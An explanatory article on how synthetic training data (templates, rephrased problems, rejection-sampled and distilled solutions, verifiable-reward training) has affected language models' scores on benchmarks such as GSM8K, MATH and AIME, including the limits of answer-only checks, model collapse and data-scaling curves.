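# Has More Synthetic Training Data Closed the Gap in Language Models' Mathematical Reasoning?

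## What gap was more training data supposed to close?

For years, mathematics was among the weakest subjects for large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the American Mathematical Society, reported that as of May 2023 no AI system could reliably solve elementary word problems. One popular remedy has been synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a program or a model rather than collected from people. A short script can generate millions of mathematics problems and another can check the answers, so developers could give a model far more practice than any textbook holds.

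More synthetic training data has helped with some weaknesses more than others. A model can score near the top in a famous exam and still make mistakes when adding two long numbers. What happens when a model trains on a problem helps explain why.

### How a model learns from a worked problem

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical school problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends in April, and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? In the accompanying solution, she sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72.

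Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on enormous amounts of general text. As *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) explains, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If Natalia's solution is in the text, the model at some point has to predict what follows "48/2 =", and it gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "24" becomes a little more probable. This procedure treats 24 only as the next token and doesn't mark it as the result of a division.

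In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training a model on problems they have chosen, and the model learns to reproduce the given solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used the same prediction objective for fine-tuning as for pretraining and changed only the text. If the solutions come from a stronger model, this is called distillation.

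Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires no worked solutions, only verifiable problems, which are problems whose answers or proofs a program can check. The model attempts Natalia's problem many times, a program compares each final answer with 72, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers who study the effect of SFT or RLVR usually compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before that training.

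A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of Cobbe and colleagues' test problems when they fine-tuned it to write out its steps, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer straight away. Natalia's problem suggests a reason, since only one addition remains once "24" is in the text. But the steps have to be good enough to build on. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that models of the time did worse on harder competition problems if they wrote a solution first.

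Test problems also differ in how far they lie from the training problems. Suppose a model has trained on thousands of problems like Natalia's, all with two steps and small whole numbers. A new problem about Omar and 36 stickers is in-distribution because it is the same kind of problem. If Natalia sells a thirty-digit number of clips, or her sales over twelve months depend on each other, the problem is out-of-distribution. This difference in kind between training and test problems is called a distribution shift.

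In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 sums of single digits, such as 4+9−8+8=13, in which zero was never one of the numbers and never the whole answer. Then they tested the models on sums like 2+6+0=8. Models the size of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) failed to generalise to zero, though they improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero in them. Leaving out a different digit did not cause this problem, so the effect of a gap in the training data depends on what is missing. Zeng and colleagues could find this out because they had built the training set themselves. The developers of most of the strongest commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only guess whether a problem is "out-of-distribution".

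### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing models. Three of them come up constantly in this subject.

Natalia's problem comes from GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. Paid writers composed its 8,500 math word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. OpenAI gave a sample of the problems to children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%, while its best system scored 55% on the same sample. The system generated 100 solutions to each problem and chose the one that a second model, a verifier, ranked highest, which made it nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3.

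Cobbe and colleagues also roughly estimated that the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80% by fine-tuning alone. That comes to about 750,000 problems, which would be expensive to hire people to write.

By spring 2026, the score registry CodeSOTA listed the leading models at about 99% on GSM8K. Scores have little room to rise, since a small share of the problems are faulty (less than 2%, by Cobbe and colleagues' estimate). These faults can also hide real failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguities, and found that the best models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems.

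MATH, also from 2021, is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one of the easier ones, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two he can choose. The answer is seven, because one group has two yellows and six have two different colours. The first models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who did not like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The researchers extrapolated from the trend in model size that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. In January 2026 the top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a 500-problem sample, was 96.4%. Vals AI, a testing company,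 no longer runs new models on it. The company also says that, because the problems have been public for years, models' training data may contain them or close copies of them, which is known as contamination.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an exam for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) describes it as 15 questions in three hours, with every answer a whole number from 0 to 999. When the natural answer is a fraction, students convert it to a whole number as the question specifies. For example, in one problem from the first exam, in 1983, students had to write the sine of an angle as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give the product mn (reproduced in MAA's *AIME Problems 1983 2011*).

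The median student gets four to six questions right, according to Vals AI's *AIME* page, which also shows how fast models improved on the 2024 and 2025 papers. Versions of GPT-4o from 2024 scored 12% to 14%, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 71%, and GPT-5 scored 93%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader in April 2026, scored 98%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, reports 97% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 paper and concludes that such competitions no longer help distinguish the strongest models.

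Even before that, the remaining errors had more to do with consistency than with difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-5 scored 69% on the hardest AIME questions of 2025 but solved each at least once in four attempts. The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts is called pass@k, so GPT-5's pass@4 on those questions was 100%, though there were only four of them.

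It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from synthetic data, because over the same years models also grew, trained in new ways and wrote longer chains of thought, and their developers did not disclose most of the details. Zeng and colleagues look instead at theorem-proving models with published methods, such as Goedel-Prover, where scaling up training data, much of it synthetic, is central. These methods are useful but weak evidence about how the undisclosed models were trained.

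### The hope and the doubt

Mathematics looked like the ideal case for synthetic data because problems are unlimited and a program can check the answers. If the 48 in the Natalia problem is replaced with any even number n, the answer is n + n/2. The even numbers up to 2,000 give a thousand problems, and combining them with fifty names and twenty kinds of goods gives a million, each with a correct answer. Nobody can do this for essays or legal advice. Another reason, for Hendrycks and colleagues, was that mathematics makes up only a small fraction of online text.

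*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) was early to test whether more training data would help. Alongside the MATH benchmark, it introduced a training collection called AMPS, with about 5 million problems generated by 100 Mathematica scripts, on topics from conic sections to eigenvalues, and another 100,000 from Khan Academy. A model with 0.1 billion parameters that was pretrained on AMPS scored 5.4% on MATH, close to the 5.6% of a fine-tuned model 130 times its size, but both scores were low. Later results were stronger. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on problems and Python solutions generated by GPT-3.5.

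The hope was that models would learn the method from enough examples. A model can't store the answer to every possible sum, so the thinking goes that the rule for adding eventually becomes the easiest way to predict the answers. MathGLM's developers claimed this kind of success for multiplication after training the model on 50 million arithmetic records. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) has perhaps the best early evidence for the hope. In it, a GPT-2 model pretrained on synthetic school problems got 99% accuracy on new problems of the same kind. The model also solved problems that needed more steps than any in its training data, and it learned to work out which quantities in a problem depend on which others, including dependencies that none of the training solutions required.

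More examples may only widen what the model has memorised. In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concludes from MathGLM's results that the model does well on multiplications in or near its training set, does worse as the numbers grow, and never learns the procedure built into a pocket calculator. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he traces this criticism to 1998, when he argued that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

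Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, made a similar point in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024). Deng said that a high-school student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit ones, but a model trained on up to nine digits typically can't. Zeng and colleagues are more cautious than Marcus. They accept that the models' olympiad results are exciting progress, but point out that, as far as anyone knows, the models had trained on mathematics of similar kind and complexity, so the results don't show that they can go beyond it.

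This is hard to settle because both sides expect test scores to rise. A model that has learned the method will do well on new problems of a familiar kind, but so will a model that has seen a very similar problem for each one. More data also makes more kinds of problem familiar. The two sides expect different results only on problems that differ from the training data in some known way, of which there are several.

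### Four gaps

The score gap is the difference between how well models and skilled people do on mathematical tests and tasks. AIME is convenient for measuring it because researchers can give a model this year's 15 questions and compare its score with the students'.

The robustness gap is the fall in accuracy when someone rewords, renumbers or reformats a familiar problem without making it harder. For example, if Natalia's problem also said that three of the clips she sold in May were blue, the answer would still be 72. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a test of GPT-4o and two Claude models on GSM8K problems with irrelevant statements like this added. Its author had to filter out additions that turned out to be relevant, because a model that takes account of a relevant remark has not made a mistake. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes the same distinction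 between a model that plainly fails a task and one whose performance looks adequate but is unstable.

The extrapolation gap is the fall in accuracy on problems that are longer, harder or differently combined than those in the training data. When the problems differ only in length, success is called length generalisation. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests this cleanly by training a small model on two-digit sums such as 49+07=056, then trying it on three-digit sums such as 201+760=0961. The test also includes numbers below 100 written in the three-digit layout. If a model fails on those, the unfamiliar format is enough to cause errors even without larger numbers.

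The calculation gap is how far a model's own arithmetic falls short of a calculator's accuracy. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AI-rithmetic* by asking models to add two random numbers of equal length and write just the answer. They tested 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and only exact answers counted as correct. This matters because models' wrong answers can look very plausible. *Why Can't Little Chatty Do Math* (2023) describes a multiplication in which ChatGPT's answer had the right number of digits and the right digits at both ends, but was wrong in between.

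A model can close one of these gaps and leave another open, partly because the tests require such different things. AIME answers never exceed 999, so a model can get full marks without being able to add forty-digit numbers. A fixed benchmark can't reveal a robustness gap because its wording never changes, and contamination can raise a model's score on it without improving the score on any reworded version.

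Problem length alone can lower a model's score, even if its error rate per step stays the same. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will solve an eight-step problem, the longest kind in GSM8K, about 92% of the time (0.99^8), but a hundred-column sum only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Tools further separate the arithmetic gap from the others. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found calculation errors so common that they trained all their models to use a calculator, so even the early GSM8K scores exclude much of the arithmetic. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it did far better on long sums than the models that couldn't, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. A developer who wants higher scores may reasonably stop at adding a tool, though this doesn't improve the model's own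 arithmetic.

A model can get the algebra right and still fail a problem on arithmetic, so closing one gap can leave another open. In an example from Vals AI, a model had to simplify 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It correctly rewrote the expression as 3 plus three squared cotangents and estimated their values as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. But it added these up to 8 instead of 9, so it answered 11 instead of 12. An olympiad gold medallist who did 20 of the MATH problems by hand also missed two through small arithmetic slips.

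## How is synthetic maths data made, and what do the checks miss?

A training example in mathematics usually has a problem and a worked solution, and developers can generate either or both. The methods are easiest to compare on one small problem. James buys five packs of beef, each weighing four pounds, at $5.50 a pound. How much does he pay? The beef weighs 5 × 4 = 20 pounds, so he pays 20 × 5.50 = $110. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this problem to illustrate its method, but the other methods could start from it too.

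### Templates and solvers

The simplest method is to vary the numbers in an existing problem, as with Natalia's clips. If James buys packs of something sold by the pound, he always pays packs × pounds per pack × price per pound, so a script can write each new problem and calculate its answer. The answers are correct by construction, so nobody has to check them.

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, built DeepMind's Mathematics dataset this way, with 2 million training questions for each type of problem. Random numbers often make bad questions. For example, two random equations in two unknowns rarely have whole-number solutions. So for most types of problem, the script picks the answer first and works backwards. One question asks for r, given that −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372. To make it, a script can choose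 r = 4 and c = −37, pick four coefficients, and calculate the right-hand sides. An answer is marked correct only if it matches the stored one character for character.

The weakness of these questions is their uniform wording. Saxton and colleagues trained a model on them, then tested it on 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds. It got 14 right, about the level of an E grade.

A language model can add variety by writing the templates. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, a collection of about 7.47 million school problems that a program generated from GPT-4's 7,473 templates. In one, which closely resembles Natalia's problem, Rosy Plascencia sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May. But each template yields about a thousand problems, so if GPT-4 misreads its own wording when it writes the solution code, the code can run without an error and still produce a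 thousand wrong answers.

Templates can be complex. The generator behind *Physics of Language Models* has more than 90 trillion solution templates, and the OMEGA benchmark uses templates for much harder mathematics. A symbolic solver, a program that manipulates equations exactly, can also supply answers to problems that a model helped write. *Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* (2024) used one to check GPT-4's solutions to 860,000 variants of GSM8K and MATH problems.

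### Rewriting and recombining problems

MetaMath changes the wording of a problem instead of its numbers. GPT-3.5 rephrases the question about James and then solves the new version, and the example stays in the dataset only if the answer is still 110. This check, called answer matching, relies on the original answer, which a person wrote.

MetaMath also rewrites problems so that they have to be solved backwards. It replaces the five packs with x, states that James paid $110, and asks for x. Each pack costs 4 × $5.50 = $22, so x is 110/22 = 5. The developers already know that x is 5, so they can check this answer too. Yu and colleagues made 395,000 examples from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, scored 41.6% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the original training set and 66.5% after fine-tuning on MetaMath's data.

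Variety helped more than volume. After the model had trained on 80,000 new solutions to the old problems, another 20,000 of the same kind added only 0.1 percentage points. Adding 20,000 backward problems instead gave a gain of 2.3 or 2.6 points, depending on their phrasing.

Answer matching also throws away good problems. GPT-3.5 reached the expected answer on 76.3% of the rephrased problems, but on only 80.7% of the originals, so most of the rejected rephrasings were probably fine and GPT-3.5 had solved them wrongly. The filter therefore leaves too few of the problems that the model generating the data can't yet solve.

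Rewritten problems also stay close to their seeds. In *MathScale*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to get further away by extracting concepts. GPT-3.5 reads a seed problem and lists the topics and "knowledge points" it tests. For the problem about James, these might be money and multiplying a unit price by a quantity. A program links concepts that occur in the same seed, then takes a random walk along the links, where the probability of each step is proportional to the number of seeds the two concepts share. A walk that starts at money might arrive at percentages, and GPT-3.5 might then write a problem about a discount on beef. About 20,000 seeds yielded 2 million problems with solutions. SynthLLM, a later project, extracts concepts from web documents.

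LLaMA-2 7B scored about the same on GSM8K with MathScale's data (66.3%) as with MetaMath's (66.2%), but it scored higher on MATH with MathScale's (31.1% versus 20.6%). MathScale's wider range of concepts is a plausible reason, though it also had five times as many examples and more varied seeds.

A newly generated problem has no human-written answer to check against. In a hand check of 100 of MathScale's problems, GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly and GPT-4 answered 87%. Tang and colleagues therefore tried using GPT-4 as a judge on 5,000 examples, and it replaced 26% of the solutions with its own. A model trained on the corrected examples did no better, averaging 10.2% over ten benchmarks, against 10.6% with the original ones. They dropped the check, so probably a quarter or more of the solutions in the full dataset are wrong.

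Majority vote is another option when there is no reference answer. *MathSmith* (Zhan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write hard problems from scratch, each based on five random concepts from the online encyclopedia PlanetMath. A second model attempts each problem several times. The problem-writing model gets a higher reward if these solutions are long, a rough measure of difficulty, and if more than half of the answers agree. Agreement suggests that the problem is clear, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

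### Collecting solutions

Generating new solutions is often easier than generating new problems. In rejection sampling, a model solves each problem many times and the developers keep the solutions that end in the right answer. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to every GSM8K training problem. They removed those with wrong answers, checked the arithmetic in Python, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. In the problem about James, one solution might first work out the total weight (5 × 4 = 20) and another the price of a pack (4 × 5.50 = 22), so both would be kept.

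LLaMA-7B improved from 35.9% to 41.7% on GSM8K by training on its own solutions in this way, and reached 49.3% when Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models. On average, 53 of the 100 attempts were correct, but only about five of those were distinct.

Rejection sampling also discards every failed attempt. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a model's wrong answers were more varied on problems it got wrong more often. The filter therefore removes the most information about those problems.

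Since 2025, many open datasets have used distillation from reasoning models, which write long chains of thought with false starts and checks of their own work. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes OpenR1-Math-220k, which has two to four solutions by DeepSeek-R1 for each problem, at least one of them correct. OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million solutions from reasoning models, according to *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026). *K2-V2* (2025) reports collecting over 250 million different problems for other models to solve, including templated tasks such as checking whether a large number is prime.

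Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, explain their checks in unusual detail. After removing easy problems, they had 347,000 that people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving forum and Stack Exchange sites. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 48 solutions to each, with different amounts of reasoning and with or without Python. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared the final answers with the reference answers, and 7.5 million solutions passed.

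A judge is useful because a script may not recognise that two differently written answers are equal, but it still compares only the answers, not the argument. Some of the reference answers also came from the model. If a forum post had no answer, or if all 16 of the model's most thorough solutions disagreed with the post's answer, Du and colleagues used the model's majority answer instead. They inspected such replacements by hand and found that the forum answers were usually faulty. But if the model makes the same error in most of its attempts, the wrong answer becomes the reference and correct solutions fail the check.

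A stricter check keeps a problem only if two teacher models both reach the reference answer. *Learning to Reason* (2025) used a judge model to apply this check to answers from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept 242,000 of 300,000 problems.

The choice of teacher model can make a large difference even when the problems stay the same. Du and colleagues trained two copies of a model on solutions to the same 50,000 problems, using 264,000 solutions each, one set written by gpt-oss-120b and the other by DeepSeek-R1. The copy trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions scored 77.1% on AIME 2025, and the other scored 59.4%.

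### Learning from the model's own attempts

In RLVR, the model's own attempts become the data. Developers have to supply little else, as the number game Countdown shows. A script picks some numbers and a target, for example 50, 42, 63 and 86 with a target of 57, and the model has to reach the target using each number once. A checking program then evaluates the model's expression. The model earns a reward for (86 − 50) + 63 − 42, which equals 57, but nothing for 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. The script can keep producing new games.

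Competition problems with known answers work the same way. These collections can be small because the model produces new attempts at every problem as it improves. DeepScaleR, a widely used collection, has 40,027 problems.

In the best-known published methods, the reward depends mainly on the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out, for instance, that DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and the right output format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

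For programming tasks, the check runs the model's code on test inputs, so it can miss errors that the tests don't cover. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that tougher tests rejected 8.82% of the attempts that had earned a reward. Close to half of the rejected programs really were wrong, which means about 4% of all rewards were undeserved. In other cases, the tougher tests were at fault.

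### A wrong argument with the right answer

All the checks on final answers miss the same kind of error. Suppose a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. How many choices are there?

The answer is nine. If the student takes both mathematics courses, there are three options for the fourth course. If she takes only Algebra, there are three ways to choose two of the three remaining subjects, and the same is true if she takes only Geometry.

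*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution by Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The model first counts the three choices that include both mathematics courses. It then considers English, Algebra and "another math course", which can only be Geometry, and counts the same three choices again. Starting from Geometry, it counts them a third time. The solution passes because the total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, is correct, even though the model found only three of the nine choices.

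In another attempt, the same model split the problem up correctly but miscounted the ways to choose two subjects from three as six. It got 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 and failed. Rejection sampling would keep the first solution and throw out the second, although the second has the better method.

Researchers disagree about how often flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer. *Self-Explore* (2024) argues that a correct numerical answer strongly suggests sound reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong numbers. This is reasonable for James's $110, but less so for a counting problem with a small answer. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions to MATH problems in which Gemma reached the correct answer, and judged four of the solutions to be wrong. For a Qwen model, it was two out of ten. *FAPO* (2025) gives a similar range for several models before reinforcement learning, with flawed reasoning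 in 20% to 40% of the attempts that reached the correct answer.

A program can check every step of a solution if it generated the problem and has a record of how the quantities depend on each other. Puduppully and colleagues did this with the kind of problems used in *Physics of Language Models*. Their checker tests whether each step uses the right earlier quantities and does the arithmetic correctly. They trained a small model only on valid solutions, and on problems like those in training, its correct answers almost always came with valid steps. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. Over half of these solutions had no arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities. The problems allow only 23 possible answers, so a wrong method is more likely to reach the right answer by chance than in most school mathematics.

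According to *FAPO*, flawed solutions help early in reinforcement learning, when a model can't yet produce many sound solutions, but later hold the model back because they earn the same reward as sound ones. Penalising them slowed progress at the start but led to better results in the end. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) instead graded the reasoning against a rubric. This cut the number of "miracle steps", where a model jumps to the right answer without a valid argument, from 175 to 50. For proofs in a formal language, a proof checker is a stronger remedy because it verifies every step.

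### Training on wrong answers

Some generated solutions with wrong answers may also be useful for training. In 2023, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on 7,473 generated solutions that all had wrong answers, and it scored 43.6% on GSM8K. It scored 41.6% when trained on the same number of human-written solutions, and 52.2% when trained on generated solutions with right answers. One of the wrong solutions was for a problem about a woman trying to beat an 84-ounce record in a contest with 4-ounce hamburgers. The solution correctly divides 84 by 4 to get 21 but leaves out the extra hamburger she needs to win.

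*Shape of Thought* tested this more thoroughly. Gemma-2-27B produced 64 solutions to each training problem, and a program sorted them by their final answers. Chandra and colleagues then picked one right and one wrong solution per problem where they could, and fine-tuned smaller models on the right solutions, the wrong ones, or human-written ones. The table gives the best test score each model reached during training.

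| Model and test | Human solutions | Generated, right answers | Generated, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | none available | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | none available | 38% | 21% |

The GSM8K results are striking, but each set had only 594 examples because Gemma-2-27B rarely got these problems wrong. The advantage on MATH is small and depends on the measure. Averaged over the training run, Llama scored slightly lower with wrong-answer solutions (15%) than with human ones (17%). Qwen already scored 53% on MATH without fine-tuning and gained nothing from the wrong-answer solutions.

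Chandra and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that generated text is easier for the smaller model to learn from because it is closer to what that model would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on both generated sets. To test this explanation, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH from 17% to 20%, and that of the larger Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, which was higher than with any other set. This is fairly good evidence that style matters, though the paraphrases may also have been clearer or more explicit.

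The other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer often contains mostly correct steps, like the one that ended in 3 + 6 + 6. To test this, solutions that were wrong throughout were added to the training set. One was for a problem about how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The answer is three, but the solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by a cube root and arrives at 9.26. When such solutions made up a quarter of the training set, Gemma-2-2B scored 18% on MATH, and when they made up half, it scored 14%. When they made up the whole set, it scored 8%, below the 12% it scored before any fine-tuning.

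So the content of the solutions matters, but the final answer is a poor measure of it. Small fine-tuning sets probably teach a model how to set out a solution as much as they teach it new mathematics. Without any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4% on GSM8K when given only the question and 39% when shown four worked examples first. Countdown leaves less room for such gains because a single wrong step usually makes the result wrong. On that task, right-answer solutions were about twice as good.

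Puduppully and colleagues found a similar limit with models trained from scratch. They paired each problem with the solution steps of a different, unrelated problem, followed by the right answer. The model still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but these were mostly short. On problems with fifteen operations, the longest in training, it got 20% right, compared with 99% for a model trained on proper solutions. On longer problems, it did barely better than always answering zero. Bad steps can therefore go unnoticed in an average score if the test has enough easy problems.

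### Model collapse

A broader worry is that models will get worse if they train on each other's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The main cause is sampling. If 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99^100), and a new model trained on that sample can't learn the method from it. Over many generations, rare cases disappear, and each model also inherits the errors of the one before.

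In the original language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace the whole dataset, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original data in every round, the damage was much smaller.

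Developers of mathematical datasets rarely work like this. Yuan and colleagues added the generated solutions to the human ones, and Tang and colleagues also mixed human-written problems into their training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that their language models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. They also proved that, for linear regression, adding the output keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

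Checking the generated examples also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained models to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard linear algebra problem, and found that selecting the better generated examples prevented collapse even when the selection was imperfect.

But a check can only remove wrong solutions, not restore correct ones that a model has stopped producing. The largest model that Yuan and colleagues tested, with 33 billion parameters, solved its training problems correctly in 89 of 100 attempts, but the correct solutions included fewer than three distinct ones per problem, and training on them didn't improve the model. It did improve when it trained on solutions from four smaller models, which together supplied almost 13 distinct solutions per problem.

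## How fast do test scores rise as synthetic data grows?

Researchers measure the effect of volume by training copies of one model on increasingly large samples of a dataset and giving every copy the same test. In many of these experiments, each doubling of the data adds a similar number of points, so each gain takes twice as many new examples as the last. MathScale's scores, for example, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples.

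Most of the published curves date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than the best models of 2026. The curves are still the clearest evidence of how the amount of synthetic data affects test scores, because the researchers knew exactly which examples they had added.

### The million-example experiments of 2024

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 would need at least about 750,000 problems to reach 80% on GSM8K by fine-tuning alone. In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write about that many for their Xwin-Math models. They showed it a problem from the training set and asked for a new one. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to solve the new problem, corrected the problem if something was wrong with it, and wrote out a solution.

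They first checked whether these problems were as good as real ones. LLaMA-2 7B scored 50.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on 7,500 real problems and 49.5% after fine-tuning on 7,500 synthetic ones. On MATH, the scores were 8.4% and 7.9%. Smaller samples gave similar results, and the synthetic problems were never more than 1.1 points behind.

They then scaled up to 960,000 synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, and the score on that benchmark rose from 49.5% to 82.6%. With 480,000 problems in the style of MATH, the MATH score rose from 7.9% to 40.6%. Scores rose by an average of 4.7 points per doubling of the data on GSM8K and 5.5 on MATH, and neither curve had levelled off. Cobbe and colleagues' estimate was therefore about right, although LLaMA-2 is a different model and was trained on solutions from a much stronger teacher model.

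Li and colleagues conclude that more data made the model more reliable without raising the limit of what it could solve. After only 7,500 examples, it solved 97.7% of the GSM8K problems and 72.0% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. More data hardly changed these figures, but the share of single attempts that succeeded kept rising. The conclusion is plausible, but the model could easily have guessed some answers in 256 attempts, especially those that are small whole numbers. Li and colleagues also found that calculation errors were easier to reduce than reasoning errors.

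Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Math*, used up to 2.5 million training examples, all written by GPT-4. The first 2.1 million, which were ordinary problems, raised Mistral-7B's score on MATH from 12.7% to 49.1%. As the gains began to shrink, the researchers added 0.4 million problems based on the two hardest levels of MATH, and the score rose to 51.2%.

They present this late jump as a substantial benefit of harder problems. Scores rose 2.1 points for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2 7B, and 1.2 for DeepSeekMath-7B, which was already pretrained on a large amount of mathematics. On the hardest level of MATH, Mistral-7B improved from 21.5% to 25.1%, but LLaMA-2 7B fell from 19.6% to 18.7%. The experiment did not test adding 0.4 million ordinary problems instead, so some or all of the gain may have come from having more data.

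The number of examples is a poor guide to scores when comparing different datasets. LLaMA-2 7B scored 40.5% on MATH with 480,000 Xwin-Math examples, but needed about 1.5 million Skywork examples to reach the same score. Grading may explain part of the difference, since Zeng, Zhong and colleagues note that different ways of reading a model's answer can shift MATH scores by up to 5 points.

### The price of halving the error

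Researchers often describe these curves with a power law, in which the error rate is proportional to the amount of data D raised to a negative power. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The error fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH.

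Because these exponents are small, halving the error takes much more data. When the amount of data grows by a factor k, the error on GSM8K is multiplied by k^−0.15, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much data. On MATH, it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much. A model that gets 60% of MATH wrong after training on 10,000 problems would need about 10 billion problems to get 30% wrong.

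The exponents vary between studies. The first and last points of the Xwin-Math curves give exponents of about 0.22 on GSM8K and 0.11 on MATH, so halving the error would take about 24 times the data on GSM8K and about 700 times on MATH. One likely reason for the difference is the starting model. Setlur and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-7B as well as LLaMA-2 7B, and a model that is already good at mathematics gains less from more examples.

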